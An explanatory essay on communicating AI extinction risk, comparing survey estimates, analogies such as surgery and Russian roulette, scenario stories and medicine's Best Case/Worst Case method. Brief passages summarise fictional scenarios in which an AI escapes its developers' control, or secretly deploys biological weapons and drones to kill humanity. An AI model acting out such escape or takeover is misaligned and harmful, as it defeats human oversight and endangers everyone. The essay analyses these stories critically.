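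The third question also describes a narrower event than the second, so its probability should be lower, but its median answer was higher. AI Impacts suggests that this could be due to chance, since different people answered the two questions, or that a specific story may seem more likely than a general one.

People who retold the comparison departed further from the survey. By May 2023, a Manila Bulletin columnist was crediting the figure to researchers whom Tristan Harris and Raskin "spoke to" (*The dark side of AI*, 2023).

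The plane analogy also left out the quarter of participants who put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero, and everything participants said about good outcomes. Participants on average gave a 24% chance to an "extremely good" outcome and 14% to an "extremely bad" one. In a fuller version, some engineers would say the flight is perfectly safe, and many would say the destination may be wonderful.

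AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2023 with 2,778 researchers. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 of them answered the second question, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is over three times the median because a minority gave very high answers. A writer can describe the same survey as "researchers say 1 in 20" or "researchers say 1 in 6". IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* gives the 5% as the mean, which hides the difference between the two. It also quotes the survey's finding that between 41.2% and 51.4% of participants, depending on the wording, gave extinction or severe disempowerment a chance above 10%. So "about half say 10%" was a rough but fair summary by then. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives medians of 5% or 10% for all three versions of the extinction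 question in 2023.

This is still the latest large survey of researchers that others use for comparison. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) used it as the human benchmark for 241 AI models that answered the same question. The models learned from human writing, which includes many published estimates, so their 10% is hardly independent evidence. Researchers' views may also have changed since 2023. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, but someone could hold that policy view whether they put the risk at 2% or 50%.

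Answers depend even more on who is asked than on how the question is worded. Before a 2026 Harvard event on AI risk, the audience gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a question adapted from the 2023 survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap between this and the survey's result partly to the kind of people who choose to attend such an event.

### Pandemics and nuclear war

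A comparison can also avoid probabilities. In 2023 hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites the statement as evidence of broad agreement that the threat is serious.

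The statement compares how much attention the dangers deserve, not how likely they are. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can sign it alongside someone who puts it at 50%. This allowed people who would have disagreed about a figure to sign the same statement, but it also means that readers can learn little from the signatures about the size of the risk. A reader could easily conclude that extinction by AI is about as likely as a nuclear war, or about as bad as a pandemic, but the signatories didn't commit themselves to either claim.

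Pandemics and nuclear wars also have no benefits, so a reader may assume that avoiding the danger from AI would mean giving up nothing of value. This does no harm in a call to reduce the risk, but it becomes a problem when someone uses the statement to argue against building superintelligence at all, because the benefits given up then matter to the decision.

### Surgery instead of roulette

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom rejects the comparison between developing superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, which Hunt and Yampolskiy had used in a 2023 article. Bostrom instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a bypass operation. The patient may die during the operation, but will die of the disease without it. People who never get superintelligence will also die, at a current rate of 170,000 a day.

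The simplest version of the argument compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Bostrom assumes that people alive today would live another 40 years on average without it, which is roughly the world's life expectancy at birth (73) minus its median age (a little over 30). If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. About 0.07% of healthy young adults in rich countries die each year, and people who faced that risk every year would live about 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007).

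Let x be the chance that the launch kills everyone at once. A person then has a chance of 1 − x of living 1,400 years, so their expected lifespan is (1 − x) × 1,400 years. This is more than 40 years if

x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

The 97% is a threshold probability, the point at which the better choice changes. Launching gives people more years on average if the probability is below 97%, and never launching gives them more if it is above.

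If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the threshold would fall to 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. The threshold would rise again if life after the launch were also better, because each year would count for more. The first two rows below come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The third applies the same formula to a launch that adds no years.

| Remaining years after a successful launch | Life as good as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
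|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |
| 40 | 0% | 50% | 90% |

The bottom left cell is Russian roulette. A player who survives has the same life as before, so no risk is worth taking. Surgery belongs in the top row, where the prize is enormous. Both comparisons use the same expected-value calculation with different prizes, so the choice between them depends on the assumed prize and hardly at all on the danger. One bullet in six chambers gives a 16.7% chance of death, which is almost exactly the mean answer in the 2023 survey, so roulette describes that estimate of the danger quite well.

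In this calculation, a 10% risk is worth taking if launching raises survivors' life expectancy from 40 years to more than about 44.4, since 0.9 × 44.4 ≈ 40. A very large benefit can justify a much higher risk, even if the benefit is unlikely. Suppose that a launch that kills nobody has a 5% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years and otherwise leaves life expectancy at 40. The average after such a launch is 0.05 × 1,400 + 0.95 × 40 = 108 years, so launching still raises overall life expectancy at any risk below 63%. Narayanan and Kapoor complained that a tiny probability of billions of deaths, which nobody can check, could appear to justify halting AI. A small probability of an immense benefit, which is also impossible to check, can appear to justify launching it.

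The heart patient analogy also makes the need seem more urgent than it is in the model. Bostrom's patient has months to live, whereas the average person in the model has 40 years. A closer medical case would be a healthy 35-year-old considering an operation that would probably add 20 years to their life but has a 30% chance of killing them that day. Under the formula, the operation is worth having because 30% is below the threshold of 33%, but very few people would have it.

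### How much a long life is worth

Bostrom knows that people don't value years so simply. Few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them at once, even if winning also paid $10,000. The paper later accounts for this caution and makes several other changes.

One change is to give future years less weight. If each year counts 3% less than the one before, a year of life 23 years from now is worth about half as much as this year. In Bostrom's model, 40 expected years then shrink to the equivalent of 18, and 1,400 to 33. The threshold for launching now or never drops from 97% to about 44%, although the danger and the medicine are unchanged.

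Bostrom adjusts for people's caution about gambling with their lives, using a standard formula and a typical value from health economics. Under that formula, a person with 40 years left would refuse the coin toss described above but accept one in which heads gave them a little over 100 years. Many people would surely refuse that too, so the adjustment is probably too small for them.

A person's age also matters. If success added 20 years to everyone's life, the threshold would be 25% for a young adult with 60 years left and 71% for an 80-year-old with eight years left. Bostrom accepts that old, sick and poor people have more reason than others to want an early launch. No single comparison can be right for everyone, because the heart patient's situation is a little like the 80-year-old's but not like the young adult's.

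Bostrom replies that people who think a life of about 70 years is complete, and that more would add little, may be thinking of pain, loneliness and decline, which the imagined medicine would remove. Even now, many old people value extra time highly. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

In the fuller models, people can also wait while researchers make the technology safer. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait in the basic timing model is about eight months. If it starts at 50%, the best wait is 9.4 years. The surgery comparison explains waiting well, because a patient can also wait for a better surgeon. But it leaves out other treatments. Bostrom says it might make sense to wait 50 years if ordinary medicine were about to slow ageing dramatically.

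### Objections to the surgery comparison

Unlike a patient who signs a consent form, humanity has not agreed to the development of superintelligence. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström complains that Bostrom's paper does not mention consent. Häggström admits that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

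When a reader raised a similar objection, Bostrom replied that the patient does make the final decision, and that working out the trade-offs can help them make it. The analysis is meant to be useful whoever ought to decide. This is a fair defence of the calculation but not of the comparison, because people who hear "surgery" think of an operation the patient has agreed to. Majority consent would not fully fix the comparison, since the minority would undergo the operation too. But a ban would also bind people who had not agreed to it, including dying people who would gladly take the risk.

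A second objection is that people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. They want their children to live and the world to go on after them. Häggström doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for living to 1,000.

In Bostrom's paper, concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while young people may want an earlier one for their parents' sake. How much concern for children matters also depends on how long people would live if the launch succeeded. For a child with 70 years left, the threshold for acceptable risk is 95% if success means 1,400 years of life, but only 22% if it adds 20 years.

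The wish for the world to go on does not cancel out in this way. Bostrom conceded in discussion that it would need a separate analysis, which the paper postpones. He also said that the paper's focus on people now alive was not a view to endorse all things considered. An earlier model shows how much this could matter, because the risk it accepts for humanity is far below 97%. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a forum post from 2021, concluded that risks of "a few percent" could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people should accept more.

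Another critic started from a footnote in which Bostrom says that the probability of doom could also mean the expected fraction of people who die. The simple model therefore treats two different events as equal. In one, there is a 97% chance that everybody dies. In the other, 97% of people certainly die and the remaining 3% live for 1,400 years. Either way, a person who does not know their fate can expect 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years, which is more than 40. Most people would find the second deal monstrous. But the critic argued that anyone who cares at all about future generations should think the first is worse, because in the second the survivors could rebuild.

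Bostrom replied that the simple model does not show that a 97% risk is acceptable, only that people would live longer on average under its assumptions. He also suggested that killing people at random may be wrong in a way that letting a technology develop is not, and that some people object to very unequal outcomes even when everyone had an equal chance. These are good reasons to treat the two deals differently, but the calculation includes neither of them, and neither makes the death of everybody look better to someone who wants humanity to survive. The paper's abstract also makes a bolder claim than the reply: "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting".

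Bostrom says in the paper that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, but a listener who remembers only the surgery analogy will probably forget this caveat.

### What a fair comparison has to include

A comparison, like any description of a risk, should cover the chance of harm, the benefit and the alternative. The speaker should also say where the estimate comes from, how likely the benefit is, what happens to people who wait, and whether the people at risk make the decision. If everyone would be harmed together, the speaker should say so, because a plane crash, a game of Russian roulette or a failed operation would leave most people in the world alive.

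The surgery comparison could meet these conditions with some changes. In the revised version, you are fairly healthy and can expect to live another 40 years. Surgeons are developing an operation that nobody has ever had. It might give you a few more years, or centuries, or nothing. The typical surgeon says there is a 5% chance that it will be fatal, but some say zero and others say far more, and none can base an estimate on past patients. If the operation goes ahead, everyone in the world will have it on the same day, including those who refuse, and if it is fatal, nobody will survive. The surgeons could practise for longer first, but some people whom the operation might have saved would die in the meantime.

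This question is much longer than "Would you board the plane?" and, unlike it, has no obvious answer. An 80-year-old woman with heart failure and a father of two small children might well give different answers.

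## Stories about what could happen

The father of two in the last comparison knows that the operation could kill everyone, but not how. He would learn how from a story, and might then feel quite differently about the danger, even if nobody mentioned its probability.

### What one story adds

Many people who hear that AI could cause human extinction ask how. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) contains a set of stories written to answer them. ("Omnicide" means the killing of all or almost all humans.) Someone who cannot think of any way for software to kill people has some reason to put the chance near zero. Even one coherent story is useful to that person because it suggests that the harm is possible, though it does not show that the harm is likely.

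A story also gives listeners something to picture, and people tend to judge how likely an event is by how easily they can think of an example. Psychologists call this the availability heuristic. Stories have an even larger role in conviction narrative theory, a psychological account of how people make decisions under deep uncertainty.

Stories can also show harm to a particular person. People often respond more strongly to one identifiable victim than to many anonymous ones, and the victim can even be the listener. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that helps people write about their own lives in an imagined future. In an experiment with 1,007 people, some spent about six minutes writing about having to wait 14 months for a specialist because of cuts to medical training grants. In another, with 894 people, some wrote about a cyberattack on satellites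 disrupting their day. In both experiments, the risk felt closer to the writers than to people who had read an expert's story on the same issue, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations.

Their views on policy changed less consistently. Writing their own story, compared with the expert's story, raised support for protecting satellites by 0.54 standard deviations, but support for science funding by only 0.16. So a risk can feel much closer to people without their wanting the government to do much more about it.

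### Two stories about AI from 2025

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. Part of the book tells the story of Sable, an invented AI that escapes its developers' control and eventually wipes out humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares present the story as one of many ways this could happen, and they predict only the ending.

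The title expresses near certainty, but only about what happens if someone builds superintelligence. A reader who accepts it still needs to know how likely that is, and one who remembers only "everyone dies" leaves this chance out. If the chance of anyone building superintelligence were 60%, and the chance of everyone dying as a result were 95%, the chance of extinction by this route would be 0.6 × 0.95 = 57%.

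*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, tells its story almost month by month. Near the end of 2027, the people in charge of the leading AI project must decide whether to race ahead or slow down, and the story splits into two endings. In one, an AI secretly infects most people with biological weapons in 2030, triggers the weapons with a chemical spray, and uses drones to kill the survivors. In the other, people stay in control.

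Kokotajlo and colleagues published forecasts with ranges of dates alongside the story, but the story itself can give only one date for each event. It also doesn't give a probability for either ending. Readers could easily assume the two endings are equally likely, although the writers began with the fatal one because it seemed most plausible to them.

### Why detail makes a story seem likelier

The main objection to judging risks by stories comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Two events can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all, because whenever both happen, each one does. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) called violations of this rule the conjunction fallacy. They found that adding a plausible cause to an event can lead people to judge the two together more likely than the event itself.

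In a 1982 study, 245 students and 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul estimated the chances of various events in 1983. Most of the people at the congress were professional analysts. Some participants saw only an outcome, while others saw the same kind of outcome together with a cause.

| Outcome | Cause added | Who estimated | Outcome alone | With the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | An earthquake in California | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% |
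| The US and the Soviet Union break off diplomatic relations | The Soviet Union invades Poland | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | Oil prices rise dramatically | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% |

The figures are geometric means. All three outcomes seemed more likely when the cause was included, although they could also have happened without it. One group of forecasters gave the invasion and the diplomatic break together more than three times the probability that another group gave the break alone. *Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay by Yudkowsky, points out that each group saw only one version, so people had no contrast that might lead them to read "a break in relations" as "a break without an invasion".

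Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect would be if its cause occurred. A diplomatic break would be quite likely after an invasion, so people raise their estimate for the whole story, even though the invasion itself is unlikely.

Another of their experiments supports this explanation. They asked students whether it was more probable that a man picked at random from a health survey had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. Fifty-eight percent wrongly chose the second. The error rate fell to 29% when the heart attack and the age belonged to two different men, so that the age no longer helped to explain the heart attack.

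Adding a motive can also make an event seem more likely. Students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked what the police might conclude. Of those given the possibility that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it as more likely than his being a drug addict. Of those given the possibility that he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police, 50% did. A lawyer or political analyst who fills gaps with plausible guesses can therefore make a case more convincing but less likely to be true.

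A long story adds many such details. In one of Critch and Tsimerman's stories, nobody intends to kill anyone. Humanoid robots become common, courts give them legal rights, they take over most work, and people become a minority of consumers and voters. Farmland then goes to solar panels and other infrastructure for machines because that pays better than growing food, and most people starve. A reader might consider each of these five steps 80% likely, given the steps before it. The chance of the whole sequence is then

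0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 33%.

If a story has five steps, each with a 50% chance of following from the one before, the ending has only about a 3% chance of happening. Few readers multiply the probabilities, so a reader who found every step likely may feel that the ending is likely too.

People are less likely to rate a specific outcome as more probable than a broader one that includes it when they are asked about numbers of cases. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% of students gave the second group the higher figure. Only 25% did so when asked how many of 100 men belonged to each group, and 11% when they also first estimated how many of the men were over 55. A reader of *AI 2027* could similarly imagine 100 possible futures and estimate in how many AI takes control at all, then in how many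 it does so by 2030 with biological weapons. This might help less, because futures are harder to count than men in a survey.

These experiments don't show how often stories mislead people in ordinary life, because the researchers designed the problems to produce errors. Scenarios also have uses unrelated to estimating probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and establish that an outcome is feasible.

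### When fiction stands in for history

In 2007, long before the story of Sable, Yudkowsky's *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* warned against arguing from invented events. When he mentioned advanced AI, people brought up *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots more than half the time. They asked "didn't that lead to nuclear war in The Terminator?" much as they might ask about a real event in a fourteenth-century city, though they did not believe the films were prophecies.

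Fiction is a poor sample of possible futures because writers choose events that make good stories. Yudkowsky borrows Bostrom's example of a film in which humanity suddenly dies out without warning. It would be no fun to watch, but that ending may be much more probable than one in which heroes drive off an army of robots. Films can therefore make people too hopeful as well as too frightened.

Even a novelist who cared only about accuracy would have to pick one outcome, whereas a forecaster can spread probability over several. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a parody in which the hero carries a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20% and a black discus with 45%. Someone who asks whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has started with one very specific possibility without first finding out which possibilities deserve attention.

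It is hard to avoid treating fiction as evidence. Yudkowsky once heard someone argue that connecting brains to computers would not make people much cleverer, because a character in a Vernor Vinge novel had such a connection and didn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware, and only then realised that he was arguing about a fictional character.

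In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) worry about the opposite reaction, in which films make a serious warning sound like a supervillain plot. They also suspect that many readers find *AI 2027* unrealistic because people underestimate exponential growth, though they did not test this.

Unlike a film, *AI 2027* was written as a forecast, and readers can compare its dates with what happens. It deserves as much weight as the reasoning behind it. But it is not a record of past events, so a reader who cites its events as precedents makes the same mistake as someone who cites *The Terminator*.

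### How unlikely stories add up

An outcome can be much more probable than any single story about how it could happen. Suppose there are ten different ways for AI to cause extinction, each with a probability of 3%, and at most one of them can happen. The chance that one of them does is 10 × 3% = 30%. A sceptic could correctly judge each story to be very unlikely and still be wrong to dismiss the danger.

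Tversky and Kahneman describe this mistake too. They argue that when people judge by imagining scenarios, an outcome that needs a series of likely steps seems more likely than an equally probable one that can come about in many unlikely ways. Their example is the success or failure of a careful plan. If a plan has five steps that each work 80% of the time, it fails 67% of the time, even though each step is unlikely to fail. Hopeful stories about AI, including the *AI 2027* ending in which people stay in control, are also chains of steps, so the same multiplication applies to them. However, a plan can fail without causing extinction.

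Critch and Tsimerman sort stories of omnicide, the killing of all humans, first by whether anyone intended to kill. They then divide the intentional cases by who intended it: a state, an institution, an individual or small group, or an AI. In their story about states, fleets of drones attack automatically when an enemy crosses a line, and each counterattack crosses another. In their story about institutions, a robotics company at war with governments vaccinates its own staff and then releases a pathogen.

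Any omnicide must fall into at least one of the five classes. If a scenario fits more than one, Critch and Tsimerman assign it to the first that fits, so that the classes don't overlap and their probabilities can be added. Someone who finds the drone story absurd has rejected only one story about how a state could cause extinction.

The list is complete as a matter of logic, so its completeness is no evidence that any of the classes is probable. One could classify alien invasions just as thoroughly. The total also depends on several assumptions:

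- The stories must exclude each other. If they were ten independent events, more than one could happen, and the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%.
- They may share a step. Suppose all ten require superintelligence, and each 3% assumes a 60% chance that someone builds it. A reader who puts that chance at 30% must halve every story at once, which brings the total down to 15%.
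- The 3% may itself be too high because of the details. If a vivid cause inflated each estimate as much as the invasion of Poland inflated the forecasters' estimate, the corrected total would be about 9%.
- The list may be incomplete, in which case the total is too low.

Some people who expect AI to cause human extinction think that how it would happen hardly matters. They point out that an amateur who plays chess against Magnus Carlsen can be almost sure of losing without being able to predict a single move. This is a good answer to someone who demands one exact story. But we know how strong Carlsen is from his past games, and his opponent has agreed to a game decided only by skill. People disagree about whether a future AI would be that far ahead of humanity, would try to defeat it, and could overcome practical obstacles in the physical world.

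### What messages about AI change

A message can make people more worried or readier to act, help them understand what might go wrong, or bring their estimate of a risk closer to the truth. A message that does one of these may not do the others. Trippenbach and colleagues note that news of a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot leads people to think such deaths are more common than they may be. They still recommend such stories for drawing attention to AI policy, "regardless of how common they may be".

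*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* (Ward and colleagues, 2024) and *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) measured people's views before and after they read about AI. The other studies below are Trippenbach and colleagues' test of campaign messages and the survey at the Harvard event, where Soares spoke about the book.

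| Study | Participants | What they read or heard | What the researchers recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward and colleagues | 1,794 people in the US, UK and Australia | A short story about one victim, or about the scale of the problem in statistics | Concern about AI risks, before and after |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 people in the US | Eighteen short messages, shown four at a time | Which message was most compelling and which least |
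| Hou and colleagues | 97 people in the US | Excerpts from three articles about severe dangers from AI | Several views about AI, before and after |
| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | 89 members of the audience | About an hour of talk, discussion and questions | Estimated risk and confidence in the estimate, before and after |

Ward and colleagues wrote stories about biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. Every story raised concern, but those with an identifiable victim raised it slightly more than those with statistical victims (b = −0.06, p = 0.016). The coefficient is negative because the researchers coded identifiable victims as 1 and statistical victims as 2.

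Vividness seemed to account for this difference. According to the text, participants rated the stories about individuals as more vivid, but a figure caption in the same post describes them as less vivid. The caption is almost certainly wrong, because the analysis found that statistical stories produced less concern through their effect on vividness, which would fit the caption only if vivid stories made people less worried.

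The most compelling story in the study was about the victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, and it was the only one that did not come from a news report. This is awkward for campaigners, because an invented victim may move people more than a real incident. The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* recommends pointing to real incidents and avoiding hyperbole, which is better for accuracy, since a real incident is at least evidence that such things happen.

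In Trippenbach and colleagues' October 2025 test, messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children, and messages about extinction came last. One message that used storytelling, about a user whose AI therapist made them "doubt what's even real anymore", did so badly that it lowered the average for mental health. This doesn't contradict Ward and colleagues, because a single sentence from an unnamed speaker gives readers very little to picture.

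The test ranked the messages against each other, so the one in last place might still have moved people if they had seen it alone. It also didn't record whether anyone signed a petition or contacted a politician. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to their own job with political action. Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise the public, and the test is useful for choosing a campaign slogan, but it doesn't measure which danger is largest.

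Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes, as some critics fear. In three experiments with more than 10,000 people, apocalyptic headlines did not make participants less concerned about present harms.

Hou and colleagues found that their alarming articles made people think worse of AI's effect on society and have less confidence in safety testing. The results were inconclusive for people's views on whether humans might lose control of AI, the subject of many extinction stories. The finding about society is stronger because participants answered the same question before and after reading. The researchers changed the questions about safety testing, which could explain part of the drop in confidence.

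At Harvard, the median estimate of the chance that AI will cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Participants chose from broad ranges, and these figures are the midpoints of 40–60% and 60–80%, so the median moved up by only one range. The mean rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of participants did not change their answer.

The change depended on how much people already knew. Of the 15 who had already heard a little about the arguments, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered theirs and none raised it. Soares gave the talk and was one of the study's two authors. The study had no comparison group, and only about half of the audience completed both surveys. Some people may also have felt they should give a higher answer after the talk.

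All four studies measured whether people were moved or changed their minds, and none measured whether a story improved anyone's understanding. Hou and colleagues came closest, by excluding readers who got fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions right. That confirms that the rest had taken in the articles, but not that they could explain how AI might cause a disaster. In the Harvard survey, people's confidence rose along with their estimates, and Soares and his co-author interpret the rise in confidence as greater clarity. But confidence rose most among people who had known little an hour earlier, and people can become surer of something without understanding it better.

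The studies didn't measure accuracy either. Nobody could measure it for extinction, because there is no known rate to compare the estimates with. For more ordinary harms, researchers could compare a story with the known rate, as the side-effect trials compared words with numbers.

### After September 2026

Trippenbach and colleagues concluded that people struggle to engage with extinction, citing the very few searches for "AI extinction" in the years after ChatGPT's release. Less than a year after their test, the response to Coxon's post showed that the subject can attract enormous attention, at least when the news involves someone who has just resigned over it. The post might have done much worse as an anonymous message in a survey.

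In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers describes his experience of that autumn. He had planned a blog post about Critch and Tsimerman's scenarios, but while he was too busy to finish it, the risk "suddenly became a hot topic" and he had to start again. He then read *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* within 24 hours and found it better than he had expected.

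Gowers had avoided the subject partly because he might then feel obliged to act. He wondered whether he could look his one-and-a-half-year-old grandson in the face if he came to believe there was a 30% chance that AI would kill everyone within five years and didn't make a big effort to reduce that chance. In October he was taking the risk more seriously, but he was still "far too uncertain" to persuade anyone of a particular position.

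## Best case, worst case and most likely case

A single vivid story can make one outcome seem more likely than it is. Doctors who use the Best Case/Worst Case method instead tell several stories about each treatment. The method, which Caton and colleagues describe for kidney patients, is probably the most developed way of describing a serious risk to one person without percentages. Gretchen Schwarze, a vascular surgeon at the University of Wisconsin, developed it with Toby Campbell, a palliative care physician, according to VitalTalk's *Best Case Worst Case*, an online course that teaches it to surgeons.

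### How the conversation goes

The original version is for very ill patients who must choose between two treatments, often a major operation and care that aims only at comfort. The doctor draws a vertical line for each treatment. A star near the top marks the best case, a box near the bottom marks the worst case, and an oval in between marks the most likely case. The doctor tells a story about each case and writes a few details beside its mark. After asking what matters most to the patient, the doctor recommends a treatment.

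Suppose an 84-year-old woman with a weak heart has a hole in her bowel. She will die within days unless a surgeon repairs it. Her surgeon might tell these six invented stories.

| | Emergency operation | Comfort care |
|---|---|---|
| Best case (star) | She spends a month in hospital and two in a rehabilitation unit, then goes home with daily help | She is awake and free of pain for about a week, with her family around her |
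| Most likely case (oval) | She has several complications and moves to a nursing home, where she needs help to wash and dress | She sleeps most of the time and dies comfortably in two or three days |
| Worst case (box) | She dies after three weeks on a breathing machine, unable to speak to her family | She dies within a day, in pain, before her son can reach the hospital |

She tells the surgeon she has always dreaded living in a nursing home. The surgeon recommends comfort care, because she would probably end up in one even if the operation saved her life. If she had said that she wanted to meet her first great-grandchild in the spring, wherever she was living by then, the same stories would have supported the operation.

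*Science and policy in extremis* (Birch, 2021), a study of scientific advice during the COVID-19 pandemic, distinguishes "normatively light" advice, which tells people which means suit which goals, from "normatively heavy" advice, which endorses a course of action. The surgeon's advice is heavy because it favours one treatment, but it rests on a goal the patient has stated. The patient can reject it by saying that the surgeon has misunderstood what she wants.

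### What a survival rate leaves out

Doctors seeking a patient's consent usually list separate complications, such as a 50% chance of kidney failure, or give the chance of survival. Stalter, Hanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Best Case/Worst Case-ICU*, object that a figure such as "a 40% chance of survival" does not describe what the treatment would be like or how the patient would live afterwards. They report that about 20% of older adults with traumatic injuries die in hospital and about 40% die within a year. A family told only that 80% leave hospital alive would not learn that about a quarter of those survivors die within the year.

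This is a good objection to survival rates, but not to numbers in general. A surgeon with good records could tell the woman that of 100 patients like her, 25 went home, 40 moved to a nursing home and 35 died in hospital. Those figures describe life afterwards in outline, and the stories add what three weeks on a breathing machine or a year in a nursing home would be like.

Another reason for using stories is that a patient cannot learn from a group frequency which outcome she will have. She cannot learn this from three stories either, but they may prepare her for more than one outcome. Schwarze said on the GeriPal podcast that the method conveys "the story that unfolds along the way" as well as the limits of what is possible, and that physicians hate uncertainty because they don't want to be wrong. A doctor who describes a wide enough range will almost never be wrong, which makes the conversation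 easier to start but also makes it hard to distinguish good forecasters from bad ones.

### Scenario planning in business

Schwarze took the idea from scenario planning, in which managers write several plausible accounts of the future instead of a single forecast. In his 1996 book on the subject, Kees van der Heijden describes a mainframe maker whose planners forecast the demand for computing power but not the form it would take. Harford suggests the planners should have thrown away their graphs and hired a science-fiction writer.

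Similarly, an accurate survival rate can still leave a patient unprepared for what her life will be like.

In *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*, Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026) call scenario planning critical for strategists in times of radical uncertainty. But a company can often prepare for several futures at once, as the mainframe maker could have done by putting some of its money into small computers, whereas the woman with the damaged bowel must either have the operation or decline it.

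### The version for intensive care

After a serious accident, surgeons often have to operate before anyone can discuss the choice, so Schwarze's group adapted the method for the days that follow. The team draws a new line on the patient's sheet each day. If the patient develops pneumonia, for example, the senior doctor describes how that changes the best case, and a colleague moves the star down. The sheet hangs in or near the patient's room, and staff use it to tell the family "what we are hoping for" and "what we are worried about". Relatives can use the back to write what the patient enjoys.

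Schwarze, Zelenski and colleagues (2020), in *Best Case/Worst Case*, explain that teams leave the most likely case out of the daily updates unless a family asks for a more exact prognosis or has to make a decision. In a version for families who were not allowed into hospitals during the pandemic, palliative care staff telephoned relatives and sent them a photograph of the sheet. Schwarze and colleagues called the response over the first four weeks "universally positive" but gave no data.

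### Early studies of surgeons and kidney specialists

In one early study, researchers taught the method to 25 surgeons. Three months later, 79% of the surgeons said it was better than their usual approach, and 71% endorsed using it, according to *Best-case, worst-case discussions could help patients understand surgery risks* in Becker's Hospital Review.

A 2017 study examined surgeons' conversations with 32 patients aged 68 to 95, 12 before the training and 20 after it. The median score on a standard scale of shared decision-making rose from 41% to 74%. A commentator in NEJM Journal Watch judged the study far too small for much valid numerical analysis.

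*Opportunities to Improve Shared Decision Making in Dialysis Decisions for Older Adults* (Zimmermann, Jhagroo and colleagues, 2020) describes training for 16 kidney specialists in Wisconsin, 15 of whom reached the required standard in practice conversations. Nine of them recorded clinic visits with 30 patients aged 70 or over. Before the training, the visits dealt with laboratory results and preparation for dialysis. Afterwards, the doctors called the decline in kidney function "bad news", presented "no dialysis" as an option and asked what the patients wanted. The median score for shared decision-making rose from 20 to 58 out of 100.

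Both studies compared conversations before and after training, without a control group. The scores were also likely to rise because the method involves presenting alternatives and asking about preferences, which is much of what shared decision-making means. So the studies are good evidence that doctors can learn the method, but much weaker evidence that patients understand their risks better.

Patients whose kidney specialist used the method were also less likely to decide to start dialysis and more likely to be referred to palliative care. Caton and colleagues describe this as a positive influence on treatment decisions. It is positive if those patients would otherwise have started a treatment they didn't want. But telling patients gloomier stories about dialysis than the facts justified would produce the same result, and we cannot tell from the pilot which happened.

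A randomised trial can answer more of these questions. *Best Case/Worst Case* (Haug, Buffington and colleagues, 2022) describes the plan for one that would measure whether patients received palliative care, their quality of life and the quality of communication. The trial enrolled 407 participants at ten US centres, and its registry entry, *A Communication Tool to Assist Older Adults Facing Dialysis Choices*, listed it as completed by May 2026.

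### A test of what patients prefer

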